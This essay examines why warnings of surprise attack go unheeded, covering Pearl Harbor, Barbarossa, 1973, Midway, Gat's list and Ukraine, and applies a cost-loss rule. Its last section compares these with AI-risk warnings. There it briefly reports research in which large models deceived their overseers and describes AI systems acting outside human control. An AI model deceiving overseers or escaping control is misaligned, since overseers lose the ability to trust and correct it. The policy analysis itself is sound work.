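Deception exploits the same habit. Itai Shapira, writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that the Germans in 1941 and the Egyptians in 1973 succeeded by reinforcing what their victims already believed. He also doubts that collecting more data would solve the problem, since abundant data can give analysts a false sense of certainty.

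A frightening leader can spread his expectations to everyone who reports to him. Genevieve Lester notes in the roundtable that Stalin's purges had replaced senior officers with inexperienced ones who had good reason not to contradict him. This may be why Golikov described something close to the real German plan but then concluded that talk of war that spring was disinformation. Historians cannot easily tell whether he believed his own conclusion.

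### Leaders who cannot tolerate doubt

Some people give up their expectations sooner than others, and in 2003 Uri Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski proposed that personality partly explains why. Kruglanski had studied the "need for cognitive closure", the desire for a definite answer, almost any answer, over continued doubt. People with a strong need for closure seize on an early answer and then shut out evidence against it. Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski argued that Zeira and his chief analyst on Egypt both had this strong need. That would help explain why Zeira did not want to switch on the listening devices in Egypt, although the risk of exposing them might also explain it.

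Bar-Joseph tested the idea more widely with Rose McDermott, a political scientist, in *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017). Almost all earlier studies had looked only at failures, and Jervis admits in the roundtable that he did this himself while telling others not to. Researchers who study only failures cannot tell whether a supposed cause, such as a stubborn leader, is just as common when warnings succeed. Bar-Joseph and McDermott therefore paired each surprise with a later test in the same war to keep many circumstances constant. In each pair they compared the influence of the stakes, organisational culture and the personalities of the people in charge.

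| War | First surprise | Later test | What the leaders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and the Soviet Union, 1941 | German invasion in June | Whether Japan would attack Siberia that autumn | Stalin accepted intelligence that it would not, and moved troops west to defend Moscow |
| Korea, 1950 | North Korean invasion in June | Chinese intervention later that year | General Douglas MacArthur disregarded the evidence and kept advancing north |
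| Israel and Egypt, 1973 | Attack of 6 October | Warning on 12 October of a new Egyptian offensive | Israel's leaders believed it, dropped plans for a ceasefire and defeated the offensive |

MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, helped him ignore the evidence. When MacArthur's troops captured Chinese soldiers, Willoughby insisted that they were North Koreans. Once it was obvious that Chinese units had entered Korea, he said they were only volunteers. Bar-Joseph and McDermott attribute MacArthur's optimism to narcissism, and Stalin's failure in June 1941 to his need for closure, his admiration for Hitler and his suspicion of a British plot.

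The pairs are less well matched than they look. Jeffrey Friedman, another of the reviewers, points out that concluding an attack will not happen is different from concluding that one will, and that leaders take warnings more seriously once a war has started. MacArthur also bore little responsibility for missing the first invasion, so Korea does not show the same man making the same mistake twice. Dahl finds the evidence of learning weak. In Stalin's case, it is largely that he rejected warnings in June and accepted intelligence in the autumn, which is the change that learning is supposed to explain. Stalin's personality presumably changed little between June and October, so it can be only part of the explanation.

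### Betts on the limits of reform

Bar-Joseph and McDermott would screen and train intelligence personnel better rather than reorganise agencies after each failure. Richard Betts was more pessimistic. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, agreed that the worst failures came mainly from leaders' psychology and not from analysts who missed the data. But he thought that intelligence failures were inevitable, because evidence is ambiguous, analysts hedge their judgments and reforms decay. He also argued that the usual remedies create new problems as they solve old ones. An essay in E-International Relations goes through his objections:

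- Assuming the worst about every threat is expensive, and it makes people less sensitive to the threats that are real.
- Putting several competing views before a leader adds to the ambiguity and lets the leader choose the view that suits existing policy.
- A devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, can lend respectability to a poor argument. Colleagues may also discount a good one because they know the advocate had to make it.
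- Merging agencies to simplify analysis causes new problems, and the old rivalries tend to return.

Betts later made a similar case against the "fusion" centres that became popular after 2001. According to the CIA's review of his book *Enemies of Intelligence*, he thought these centres reduced competition between analysts and created new barriers to sharing information. He also expected little from teaching leaders about their own biases, because they have so little time. He recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he had never managed to read all the analyses relevant to his work.

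Two crises less than a year apart show the trade-off between relying on raw reports and relying on finished analysis. A Senate committee complained that American decision-makers in the 1974 Cyprus crisis paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to considered analysis. Betts notes that before the October 1973 war, officials made largely the opposite mistake, disregarding warning signs that contradicted finished estimates. A rule that gave raw reports more weight would have helped in 1973 but done harm in 1974.

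Israel's experience since then gives Betts some support. Its military intelligence set up a devil's-advocate unit after 1973, and the unit still existed when Hamas attacked in October 2023. According to Barnea, the Agranat Commission's most substantial proposal was an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, independent of the army. Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of military intelligence, took the post but resigned after a year, citing a lack of resources and cooperation, and nobody has held it since. Betts would see this as a typical case of a reform decaying, but Barnea argues that nobody knows what the major reforms proposed for Israel would have achieved, because Israel never carried them out. Betts also accepted that small reforms could make errors less frequent, so his claim is more modest than the word "inevitable" suggests.

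All these remedies are meant to correct leaders' beliefs, so they would help little when a leader believes a warning but does not act on it.

### Unwelcome news and expensive responses

The attacks of 11 September 2001 may be the best example of a warning that leaders believed. Jack Davis, who wrote about analysis for the CIA, reviewed the public record in *Strategic Warning* (2003). He concluded that intelligence agencies had given strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States, and that responsible officials had received and believed it. Studies had begun to recommend tougher screening of air passengers, closer cooperation between intelligence and law enforcement, and stricter enforcement of immigration law, but the government did not take measures that matched the threat. Davis reports that some observers call this an "inconvenient warning", because officials accepted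 it at one level but not firmly enough to accept the political and economic consequences of acting on it.

A warning is especially inconvenient when it implies that a leader's policy has failed. Stalin wanted to delay war until he had modernised his army, and a German attack in 1941 would mean that his pact with Hitler had not given him enough time. Israel's senior command had long assumed that it was deterring Hamas, and treating Jericho Wall as an active plan would have meant giving up that assumption. Betts found that leaders who received conflicting assessments during the Vietnam War also tended to prefer the optimistic ones that supported their policy. These leaders kept their beliefs because they needed them to be true, whereas in Jervis's account people keep a belief because past evidence seems to support it.

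Responding to a warning can also do harm. A full mobilisation would have taken much of Israel's workforce away from its jobs. Stalin feared visible preparations would provoke Germany, and Meir refused to strike first because Israel might then lose American support. Barnea counts Ukraine's leadership in 2022 among those who disregarded a correct warning, but Volodymyr Zelensky told the Washington Post that August that warning his people openly would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. If that was his reason at the time, he was at least partly weighing the economic damage a public warning would do.

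*The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) gave the general problem a name. Writing about crises abroad that build up slowly, George and Holl argued that earlier warning would not by itself bring earlier action, because leaders have an incentive not to take a warning seriously. Once they accept it, they have to decide what to do, and often every option is unattractive. Waiting lets them put off that decision, and the crisis may even pass. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* finds that even robust systems for warning of conflict still rarely lead to timely political action.

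Leaders may also have personal reasons to wait. A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer argues in The Cipher Brief that a leader who acts on a false warning visibly bears the consequences alone, while one who ignores a true warning shares the blame with colleagues and predecessors. His main example is Ukraine, where governments imposed the most consequential sanctions only after Russia had invaded. He contrasts this with the company whose intelligence team he led, which moved its employees before the invasion. He attributes the difference to how institutions handle warnings, but a simpler explanation is that moving employees costs far less than imposing sanctions on a large energy exporter.

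### The cost-loss rule

A short calculation, which meteorologists have long used to work out the value of a forecast, shows how much the price of responding should matter. Suppose that a danger has probability *p*, that a response costs *C* whether or not the danger comes, and that the response would prevent a loss of *L*. A leader who responds pays *C*. A leader who does nothing loses *L* with probability *p*, which is an average loss of *p* × *L*. Responding is therefore the cheaper choice when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, or equivalently when

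*p* > *C* / *L*.

Under the cost-loss rule, a leader should respond to a danger when its probability exceeds the cost of the response divided by the loss it would prevent. If the loss is 100 and the response costs 2, the threshold is 2%. If the response costs 30, the threshold rises to 30%.

In the invented century described earlier, leaders hear twenty-three warnings and four are right, so any one warning has about a 17% chance of being right. A leader should make the response that costs 2 each time and never make the one that costs 30, because making the expensive response every time would cost 690 and prevent losses of only 400. If the expensive response is the only one available, a sensible leader will suffer four disasters in the century, each after a correct warning that historians will later find in the archives.

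The rule also shows why being right most of the time is not enough. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. The official said that worried colleagues predicted war every year, and that he disagreed each time and was wrong only twice. He was right in more than nine years out of ten, but whether Britain should have prepared for war depends on what the preparations would have cost and how much of the damage of two world wars they would have prevented.

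The risk of provoking a war can make even a minor response a bad choice. Suppose the response with a direct loss of 2 also has a one-in-five chance of starting a war, with a loss of 100, if no attack was coming. When a warning has a 17% chance of being right, the risk of starting a war adds about 16.5 to the expected loss from responding. The total is about 18.5, slightly more than the expected loss of about 17 from doing nothing.

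The threshold also depends on whose harm the leader is counting. If responding would do 30 units of harm and an unanswered attack would do 100, the country is better off responding once the danger is more than 30% likely. But a leader who feels all the harm from responding, and expects to be blamed for only half the harm from an attack, will wait until the danger is 60% likely.

This simple version of the rule leaves out the option of waiting. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which applies decision analysis to Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who can either alert a leader now or wait for more evidence. The choice depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving, since waiting improves the evidence but leaves less time to respond.

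### Misjudging the danger or declining to pay

Under the rule, a leader who does not respond may have misjudged the probability, or judged it correctly and found the response too burdensome. Wohlstetter, Jervis, Kam and Kruglanski help explain the misjudgment. Their theories explain little when a leader believes the warning, as officials apparently did before September 2001. The remaining explanations are the burden of responding, the fear of provocation and the incentive to put off a hard decision. Commitment to a policy can make the danger seem less likely or make the response more burdensome.

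Easy responses help to tell the two kinds of leader apart. Refusing a response whose burden is 30% of the harm it would prevent is reasonable at any probability below 30%. If the burden is only 2%, refusal implies either that the leader thinks the danger very unlikely or that the response has some less obvious drawback. At Pearl Harbor, Short could fairly easily have run his radars past seven in the morning. He and Kimmel accepted that war was coming, so they mainly misjudged the chance that it would come to Hawaii.

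In 1973 Israel's leaders faced both problems within a day. On 5 October they put the regular army on its highest alert but did not call up the reserves, which would have cost far more. That was reasonable for leaders who thought the danger was real but fairly unlikely, and the main fault was in Zeira's estimate. By the next morning they believed that war was coming, and argued only about the drawbacks of responding.

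The night before the Hamas attack is harder to classify. Barnea argues that the officers considered how likely an attack was but neglected how bad it would be. An alert along the border before dawn would have been a small burden compared with the possible loss, so even a low probability would have justified it. He also mentions the view that they underestimated the damage as well as the probability, because they thought too little of Hamas and too much of their own defences. The officers also worried that an alert would reveal how Israel was listening, which was a real drawback but surely a small one next to what followed.

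Stalin's fear of provoking Germany could have justified keeping his troops quiet even if he had thought an attack fairly likely. But it doesn't explain why he called a well-placed source a disinformer, so he must also have underestimated the chance of an attack.

The two errors may also have reinforced each other. Betts argued that analysis and decision interact rather than simply occurring in sequence. A leader who dreads having to respond has a motive to find the warning unconvincing, so what looks like disbelief may partly be reluctance to act. Better evidence may not be enough to persuade such a leader, but a cheaper or less provocative response might make the warning easier to believe.

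## Did the surprises come from unreceptive leaders or from missing intelligence?

The reasons leaders disbelieve warnings matter most if leaders usually receive good ones. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) argued that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe their intelligence services, and seldom because the services fail to warn them. European leaders received many signals before Germany attacked in the west in 1940. Stalin had abundant warning too. Betts found similar missed opportunities before Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars. He complained that scholars kept asking how to improve intelligence collection, when the harder problem was getting governments to respond to the warnings they already had.

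If Betts is right, better intelligence collection will prevent few surprises, because leaders will disbelieve the extra warnings too. The case for AI policies that do not depend on a warning relies heavily on this claim.

### Dahl's two conditions

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, thinks the warnings were often not good enough. *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (Dahl 2013) compares attacks that succeeded with attacks that failed. Under his theory of preventive action, prevention requires both precise tactical intelligence and decision-makers who are willing to listen to it and act on it. Dahl agrees with Betts that receptivity matters, but he thinks general warnings are common and rarely persuade anyone to act, so a service that has only a general warning has not yet done its part.

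His clearest evidence comes from terrorism. Before the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, intelligence officials understood that the enemy was hostile, but they had nothing specific enough to make anyone act. A 1993 plot to attack New York failed because officials had specific intelligence about it and took the threat seriously after the World Trade Center bombing earlier that year.

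Dahl's evidence on conventional war is thinner. Herman Reinhold, who reviewed the book for Air University Press, found its nine short studies of conventional attacks cursory and too American in outlook. The one on the 1973 war, for example, covers why American analysts failed to foresee the attack but not how receptive Israel's leaders were. Dahl's argument about conventional attacks depends mainly on comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later.

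### Why the warning worked at Midway

Joseph Rochefort led the Navy's codebreakers in Hawaii. According to the National WWII Museum, he felt personally responsible for failing to detect the attack on Pearl Harbor, and his team worked night and day afterwards on JN-25, the main Japanese naval code. By the spring of 1942 they could read a small part of the traffic, which pointed to a large operation against a place the Japanese called AF. The codebreakers reconstructed the Japanese map grid and concluded that AF was Midway, a small American base north-west of Hawaii.

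*The Battle of Midway* (Wirtz, 2025) describes how Admiral Chester Nimitz, who now commanded the Pacific Fleet, let Rochefort test whether "AF" meant Midway. The garrison there falsely reported by uncoded radio that its freshwater plant had broken down. Soon afterwards, a coded Japanese message said that AF was short of water.

On 27 May Edwin Layton, the fleet's intelligence officer, told Nimitz to expect air strikes on the morning of 4 June, from the north-west on a bearing of 325 degrees. He thought the defenders would sight the Japanese at about seven o'clock, 175 miles from Midway, and he was very nearly right. Nimitz had nine days, just enough to rush repairs to the carrier *Yorktown* and have three carriers waiting near Midway. Their aircraft ambushed and sank the Japanese carrier force. *The Battle of Midway* (Munson, 2016) calls the battle a turning point in the war.

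The forecast was precise, but other officers still doubted it. The Army on Oahu, which was responsible for defending Pearl Harbor, thought the Japanese were coming back there. The War Department worried about a raid on the West Coast. Some officers suspected a Japanese deception, and General Marshall later told Congress that the evidence had seemed "a little bit too thick", because one Japanese unit had given Midway as its postal address. Safford adds in *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway*, an account posted online in 2020, that Nimitz had to choose between Rochefort's team and rival codebreakers in his own service.

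Wirtz attributes Nimitz's decision mainly to his trust in the officers advising him. But those officers had failed to foresee Pearl Harbor, so Nimitz and his staff asked them how they had reached their conclusions. Nimitz also knew that responding was his job, and did not wait for Washington or the commander on Midway to act.

His response would also have done little harm if the forecast had been mistaken, because his carriers could still have protected Pearl Harbor from their waiting position. Safford records an argument made at the time that preparing for an attack that never came might make the fleet look silly, but would leave the ships time to refuel and return to station. Being unprepared for a real attack, the argument went, would mean another Pearl Harbor. This is the reasoning behind the cost-loss rule. The response still carried some risk, though, as Marshall worried that the carriers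 might be in the wrong place.

Midway shows that precise intelligence and receptive commanders together can prevent a surprise. It cannot show which mattered more, because too much had changed since Pearl Harbor. The country was at war, the codebreakers could read more, and the fleet had a new commander and had recently suffered a disaster. Reviewers of Dahl's book disagree about what he found. Reinhold reads him as saying that both precise intelligence and receptive commanders were missing before Pearl Harbor. Jamie Sculerati, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, reads him as saying that analysts had the information and presented it before both battles, and that only the commanders' receptivity differed. On Sculerati's reading, Dahl's conventional cases support Betts, and only his terrorist cases count much against Betts.

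### How good was the evidence in 1941?

The Americans had plenty of strategic warning before Pearl Harbor. Small Wars Journal says they had been planning for war with Japan for decades, and calls the attack only a tactical surprise. An essay in E-International Relations that draws on Dahl also classes most of the warnings as strategic, but it identifies several specific tactical warnings around Hawaii. It concludes that most of the warnings went unheeded.

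Other scholars doubted that anyone could have predicted the attack on Pearl Harbor from the evidence available. They include Ariel Levite, whose *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) also studied Pearl Harbor and Midway, and David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking who wrote *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991).

The most useful evidence may have been in Japanese naval messages that nobody translated until 1945. Parker studied these messages in a volume of the *United States Cryptologic History* series. They showed that Japan was exercising a massive carrier strike force, and that its main objective lay somewhere in the Pacific far from Indochina and the Philippines. An officer who read them in November 1941 would have had good reason to doubt that Japan would attack only in the western Pacific.

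Part of the delay came from the mail, according to the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association. Listening stations in Asia and the Pacific sent their intercepts to Washington mostly by ship and rail, which could take two months. The intercepts from November and December were still on their way when the attack came, and Washington could reportedly read only about a tenth of the code anyway. The Japanese had also taken great care to hide the fleet. The U.S. Naval Institute's *How Japanese Did It* (2009) credits their success to deception, radio intelligence, codes and secrecy.

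With more money, the United States could have obtained some of the intelligence it lacked before Pearl Harbor. Additional codebreakers and a faster way to send intercepts might have produced a much better warning.

Other accounts put more weight on belief. The CIA's *Pearl Harbor Estimating* blames a faulty stereotype of Japan for the failure to foresee the attack. In *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference*, Frank argues that histories of the attack neglect three warnings that came that morning. Reacting quickly to them could have put American forces on alert and reduced casualties. These accounts are compatible with Parker's. Better intelligence was more likely to have prevented the attack, but more receptive officers in Hawaii could have limited the damage.

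### What a record of failures leaves out

Historians know far more about what officials heard before disasters than about what they heard in ordinary months. Pearl Harbor led to seven administrative investigations and a congressional inquiry whose record fills thirty-nine volumes, according to The New York Review of Books. A search on that scale will turn up reports that look like warnings to anyone who knows what happened next. Nobody has a reason to search the files of a quiet year as thoroughly, though such a search might also find alarming reports.

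Studying only failures also makes leaders look less receptive than they are. Suppose that leaders in the invented century acted on 70% of correct warnings instead of 30%. Of the five dangers, the services would miss one and warn of four, and leaders would ignore about 1.2 of those four warnings, for a total of 2.2 surprises on average. A historian who studied only the surprises would find that more than half followed a correct warning, and might wrongly conclude that leaders usually ignore warnings.

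Successes are hard to add to the record because they attract little notice and often remain secret. The Army War College's War Room, introducing a podcast with Betts, describes thwarted attacks as far more numerous than successful ones. Collecting only successes is no better. The CIA's *Intel in War Decisive* describes five battles, including Midway, in which good intelligence and a leader willing to use it brought victory, but these cases can't show how often commanders with both advantages lost.

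Dahl's book lists failed plots against American targets between 1987 and 2012, which is an improvement. But a failed terrorist plot often leads to arrests and a trial, while a government that cancels an invasion may leave no evidence for historians.

### Thirteen surprises out of thirteen

Azar Gat tried to avoid picking cases by counting all of them. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, lists every attempt in the twentieth century to begin a war with a strategic surprise. He finds thirteen and says that all of them succeeded:

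- Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and on Pearl Harbor in 1941
- Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941
- North Korea's invasion of the South, and China's entry into the Korean War, in 1950
- Israel's attacks on Egypt in 1956 and 1967
- China's attack on India in 1962
- the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968
- the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973
- Iraq's invasions of Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990
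- Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982

Gat infers that biased, closed-minded or conformist leaders cannot be the explanation, because some of the thirteen victims must have had better leaders than others, yet all of them were surprised. He puts more weight on how easily a government can misread an enemy's build-up. Armies massing on a border are usually visible, but they may be there to make a threat, hold an exercise or defend against an attack. In 1990, American satellites showed the Iraqi forces near Kuwait, but the US government thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing to win a disputed oil field. Long periods of peace also make warnings harder to believe. Gat repeats Eli Zeira's story about two parrots, a red one that predicts war every day and a blue one that predicts peace. After the blue parrot has been right for thousands of days, few people will listen to the red one.

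Gat's list is a problem for explanations based on personality and much less of one for Jervis's. A trait that varies from leader to leader, such as the need for closure that Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski found in Zeira, cannot by itself explain a result that never changes. But as Jervis argues, everyone interprets new evidence in the light of what they already expect, and that shared habit could produce the same result every time. The list doesn't favour missing intelligence either, since Gat himself says that in almost all of the thirteen cases the victim could see the forces gathering.

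A bigger problem is that the list omits attacks that never took place. An attacker who finds the victim alert can wait or give up. Gat considers this objection but still finds it astonishing that every attack that went ahead achieved surprise. It would be less astonishing if attackers went ahead only when their victims seemed unprepared. For example, Israel went on alert in the spring of 1973, and no war followed. Egypt may never have meant to attack then, or the alert may have helped to put off an attack, but either way the episode would be missing from Gat's list.

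The list may be incomplete even for attacks that happened. In December 1971 Pakistan bombed Indian airfields, hoping to catch the Indian air force on the ground, but India had expected the attack and protected its aircraft. Gat could fairly answer that the two armies were already fighting in East Pakistan, so the war had already begun. Thirteen is also a small sample. If one surprise attack in ten failed, there would still be about a 25% chance of thirteen successes in a row.

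Gat also counts the 1973 war as a complete surprise, although his account shows that Israel was partly prepared. In the days before the attack, the army sent another brigade to the Golan Heights because of the Syrian forces it could see, raising the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. Zeira was still predicting no war at the time. The spring alert had already led the army to move a reserve brigade's camp closer to the front. Gat thinks these two moves saved the Golan.

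So Gat's conclusion is milder than Barnea's summary of it. He accepts that Israel cannot keep its reserves mobilised for long. He wants it to keep seeking warnings but never rely on them fully, and to always have enough defences in place to prevent a collapse.

### Ukraine in 2022

Gat names one exception from this century. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American intelligence announced that an attack was imminent and gave a date, which was two days early. Dahl says prevention requires this kind of precise warning. Gat suspects that the Americans had a source high in the Russian leadership.

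Several governments heard the warning that Russia would invade Ukraine, so comparing their responses comes close to a test of receptivity. President Biden's administration fully accepted the warning. Ukrainian officials thought Putin was using threats to extract concessions, and the French and German governments remained unconvinced. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) reports that the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to make a difficult journey out by land. His presence there suggests that precise intelligence was not enough to persuade.

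This is probably the best evidence that receptivity matters separately from the quality of a warning. But it isn't a clean test, because American officials may have seen more of the underlying evidence than their allies did. Ikani also attributes much of the doubt to earlier American mistakes, above all the false claims about Iraqi weapons two decades before, and the surprise at the fall of Kabul in 2021. A French insider said that his colleagues considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation". So the allies were unreceptive partly because past intelligence had been bad. If a service is right more often, its listeners may eventually become more willing to believe it.

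### Between the analyst and the leader

Betts also complained that writers treat surprise as all or nothing. Ikani makes the same complaint about "success" and "failure", and proposes grading a warning on three dimensions, each with a five-point scale from full success to complete failure. The analytical dimension is whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension is whether their warning reached the people who could act. The political dimension is whether those people took it seriously and judged it on its substance. A leader who considers a warning carefully and rejects it for good reasons can therefore still score well.

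Ikani applies the scale to three cases:

| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success or failure |
| Warnings to the European Union before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success or failure | Near success | Significant failure |

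The Crimea case fits Betts's thesis best. The EU's consulate in Crimea reported troop movements, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly warned their colleagues, who dismissed them as hawks. Several of those colleagues' countries had strong energy ties to Russia.

In the 2016 case, the main failure came before any leader had a decision to make. Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group and told the Americans in 2015 what it had found. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) learned that summer that the group was inside the computers of the Democratic National Committee, the party's governing body. An FBI agent called the committee's switchboard, which put him through to a general help desk. An employee who later spoke to him doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and the Central Intelligence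 Agency briefed the White House on Putin's role only in August. By then the stolen emails were public.

Collecting more intelligence or having a more receptive president would not have done much to fix the problem at the help desk. Something similar happened in 1941, when Washington decoded Tokyo's request for ship positions in Pearl Harbor but did not send it to Kimmel. Some of the failures that Betts and Dahl argue over may also be cases where intelligence was collected but did not reach the people who needed it.

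Ikani chose her three cases to illustrate the scale and graded them by her own judgment, so the table isn't a reliable way to estimate which dimension fails most often. A wider set of cases that included successes as well as failures, graded by several people independently, would be a better guide.

### What better intelligence would add

The invented example shows how much depends on the answer. A government responds to a danger only if its services detect the danger and its leaders then act on the warning. With a detection rate of 80% and a 30% chance that leaders act, the chance of a response is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. The table gives the results of three possible improvements:

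| Improvement | Detection | Receptivity | Chance of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Better detection | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| More receptive leaders | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Better detection that also persuades leaders | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |

If receptivity stays at 30%, better detection helps little, because even an intelligence service that never missed a danger would raise the chance of a response only to 30%. Doubling receptivity would help far more, but leaders who were readier to act on every alarm would also act on about eleven of the century's nineteen false alarms, instead of about six.

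The last row shows the result if more precise intelligence persuades some leaders who would have ignored a vaguer report, raising receptivity from 30% to 50%. Better intelligence then helps almost as much as doubling receptivity directly. Betts's thesis is therefore an argument against spending on intelligence only if leaders' willingness to act depends little on how good the intelligence is.

The cases suggest that leaders' receptivity depends partly on the intelligence they receive. The false report of a water shortage at Midway turned a good guess about the target into something close to proof. Israel's leaders doubted that war was coming until Marwan told them it would begin the next day. Even Stalin alerted the border districts once a German deserter said the attack would come before dawn. The governments in Paris and Berlin are counterexamples, as is Stalin's dismissal of Merkulov's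 report a few days before the deserter's warning.

Precise intelligence is also rare. Wirtz stresses that warning services usually report only that a rival is becoming more able to act, which is vaguer than Layton's forecast. Layton could be so exact partly because the Japanese navy was already moving. Copple also thinks it is a mistake to count on unambiguous warning. A government can pay for more collection and still get few reports precise enough to persuade leaders, so the 50% figure may be optimistic.

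### Is it "usually receptivity"?

Of the four surprises described earlier, only the German invasion of 1941 fits Betts's thesis closely. Soviet intelligence repeatedly warned Stalin, who did not believe it. In 1973 and 2023, the people who disbelieved the warnings were mostly senior intelligence and military officers. The head of military intelligence told Meir's ministers that war was unlikely, and Netanyahu heard nothing until Hamas had attacked. Pearl Harbor fits the thesis only in part. In January 1941 Ambassador Grew reported to Washington a rumour of a planned surprise attack there, and naval intelligence did not believe it. But the rumour was more than ten months old by December, and no decoded message had named Pearl Harbor as a target.

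The claim that surprises usually come from unreceptive leaders is easier to defend if "leaders" includes the generals and intelligence chiefs who decide what reaches the top. Before most of the well-studied surprises, someone with authority had evidence that deserved more attention than it received. That is enough to say that unreceptive leaders often contribute to surprise. It is harder to defend saying that they usually do, because nobody has a good count of the warnings that leaders heeded, and because the missing intelligence was important at Pearl Harbor, at least.

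The record gives even less support to the idea that better intelligence makes no difference. Precise warnings have changed minds several times, though often very late. Marwan's warning came too late for Israel to call up all its reserves before the war began.

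## How does a warning about AI differ from a warning of attack?

Ashraf Marwan could tell Israel who would attack and on what day. Few warnings about AI could be so exact. The danger may come from a company's newest model or from an AI system acting without permission, and perhaps nobody intends harm. Several findings about surprise attack depend on there being an enemy, so they may not apply to AI.

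| | Warning of attack | Warning about AI | Effect on the chance that it goes unheeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | An enemy with a target and a date | Often no enemy, target or date | Mostly raises it |
| Build-up | Ends in a single event | Continues from model to model | Raises it, though leaders get more chances to respond |
| Evidence | Mostly in government hands | Largely in the hands of companies | Raises it |
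| Disputes among experts | Mainly whether the attack will come | Also what would follow and which response would help | Raises it |
| Main response | Strengthens the defender | Slowing development may strengthen a rival | Raises it for slowing down, much less for cheaper measures |
| Preparation | Rehearsed plans, such as calling up reserves | Few rehearsed plans | Raises it |

### No enemy and no date

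Erik Dahl found that people rarely act on vague warnings. A warning of attack can become more precise as the day approaches, because troops move and orders go out. But if AI gradually makes it easier for amateurs to break into computer networks, analysts won't later be able to name a day when the danger begins.

Military planners may also be slow to see such a danger as theirs to deal with. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a powerful AI system outside human control as a blind spot in defence planning, which assumes human opponents. Such a system might be impossible to deter or threaten.

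The lack of an enemy makes some things easier. Nobody has to guess a foreign leader's intentions, and a developer can test a model as often as it likes. A skeptical official could ask to watch the model break into a practice network, whereas Golda Meir had no such way to check Marwan's report. But tests can mislead. Generous and colleagues cite research in which large models deceived their overseers, so deception may be a problem even without a foreign power.

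The slow growth of AI capability also makes it hard to see when to act. Suppose, with invented figures, that a response is worth making once a danger is more than 30% likely. The likelihood is 5% with the first model and rises by two percentage points with each new one. The fourteenth model raises it from 29% to 31%, enough to justify the response, but this increase is no bigger than the earlier ones. A leader who asks only what has changed since the last model will never find a reason to act. However, a leader who wrongly dismisses a warning about one model may still have time to accept the next.

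Gradual progress isn't always slow, either. According to Generous and colleagues, the accuracy of computer predictions of the most complex protein structures rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. An analyst who extended that trend would have expected predictions to reach the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold in the 2070s, decades later than they did.

### Company evidence and divided experts

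In 1941 the American government decoded Japan's messages itself, but the first people to see a dangerous capability in an AI model will often work for the company that made it. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that one of the government's difficulties with the technology is that the government isn't developing it.

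A company may profit from exaggerating a model's danger, because that makes the product seem powerful, or from playing the danger down to avoid delay. An official who knows this has some reason to doubt the company's reports, whether they are alarming or reassuring. Stalin had a similar reason to doubt Churchill's message of April 1941. Company executives may also have the authority to act on a warning. They can hold back a model faster than a government could make them, but the delay would cost the company money.

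Independent experts can check a company's evidence, but they disagree about what rapid progress implies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives several answers. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as people, with some autonomy. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. James Fearon doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence and worries more about small groups gaining weapons of mass destruction.

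Israeli officers in 1973 disagreed about whether Egypt would attack, but none of them thought an attack might make Israel safer. With AI, a leader can accept that progress is rapid and still find experts recommending opposite policies. The leader can then choose the advice that suits existing policy, as Betts observed of competing assessments generally. An advantage of open disagreement over the near-consensus in Israeli intelligence is that somebody will probably voice the warning.

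### Responses that may help a rival

Slowing AI development could make a country weaker against a rival that carries on, whereas calling up reserves, though expensive, makes it stronger against the enemy it fears.

Suppose slowing down costs 30 and would prevent a loss of 100. Under the cost-loss rule, it is worthwhile once the danger is more than 30% likely. If a rival carries on and gains an advantage that adds 20 to the cost, the threshold rises to 50%. The rival might also cause the same disaster. If slowing down alone would therefore prevent a loss of only 50, the threshold rises to 100%, and even a leader who fully believed the warning would have no reason to slow down. If the rival slowed down too, the threshold would return to 30%.

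Many other responses, such as further testing or better protection against theft, would give a rival little or no advantage, so fear of a rival is no reason to refuse them.

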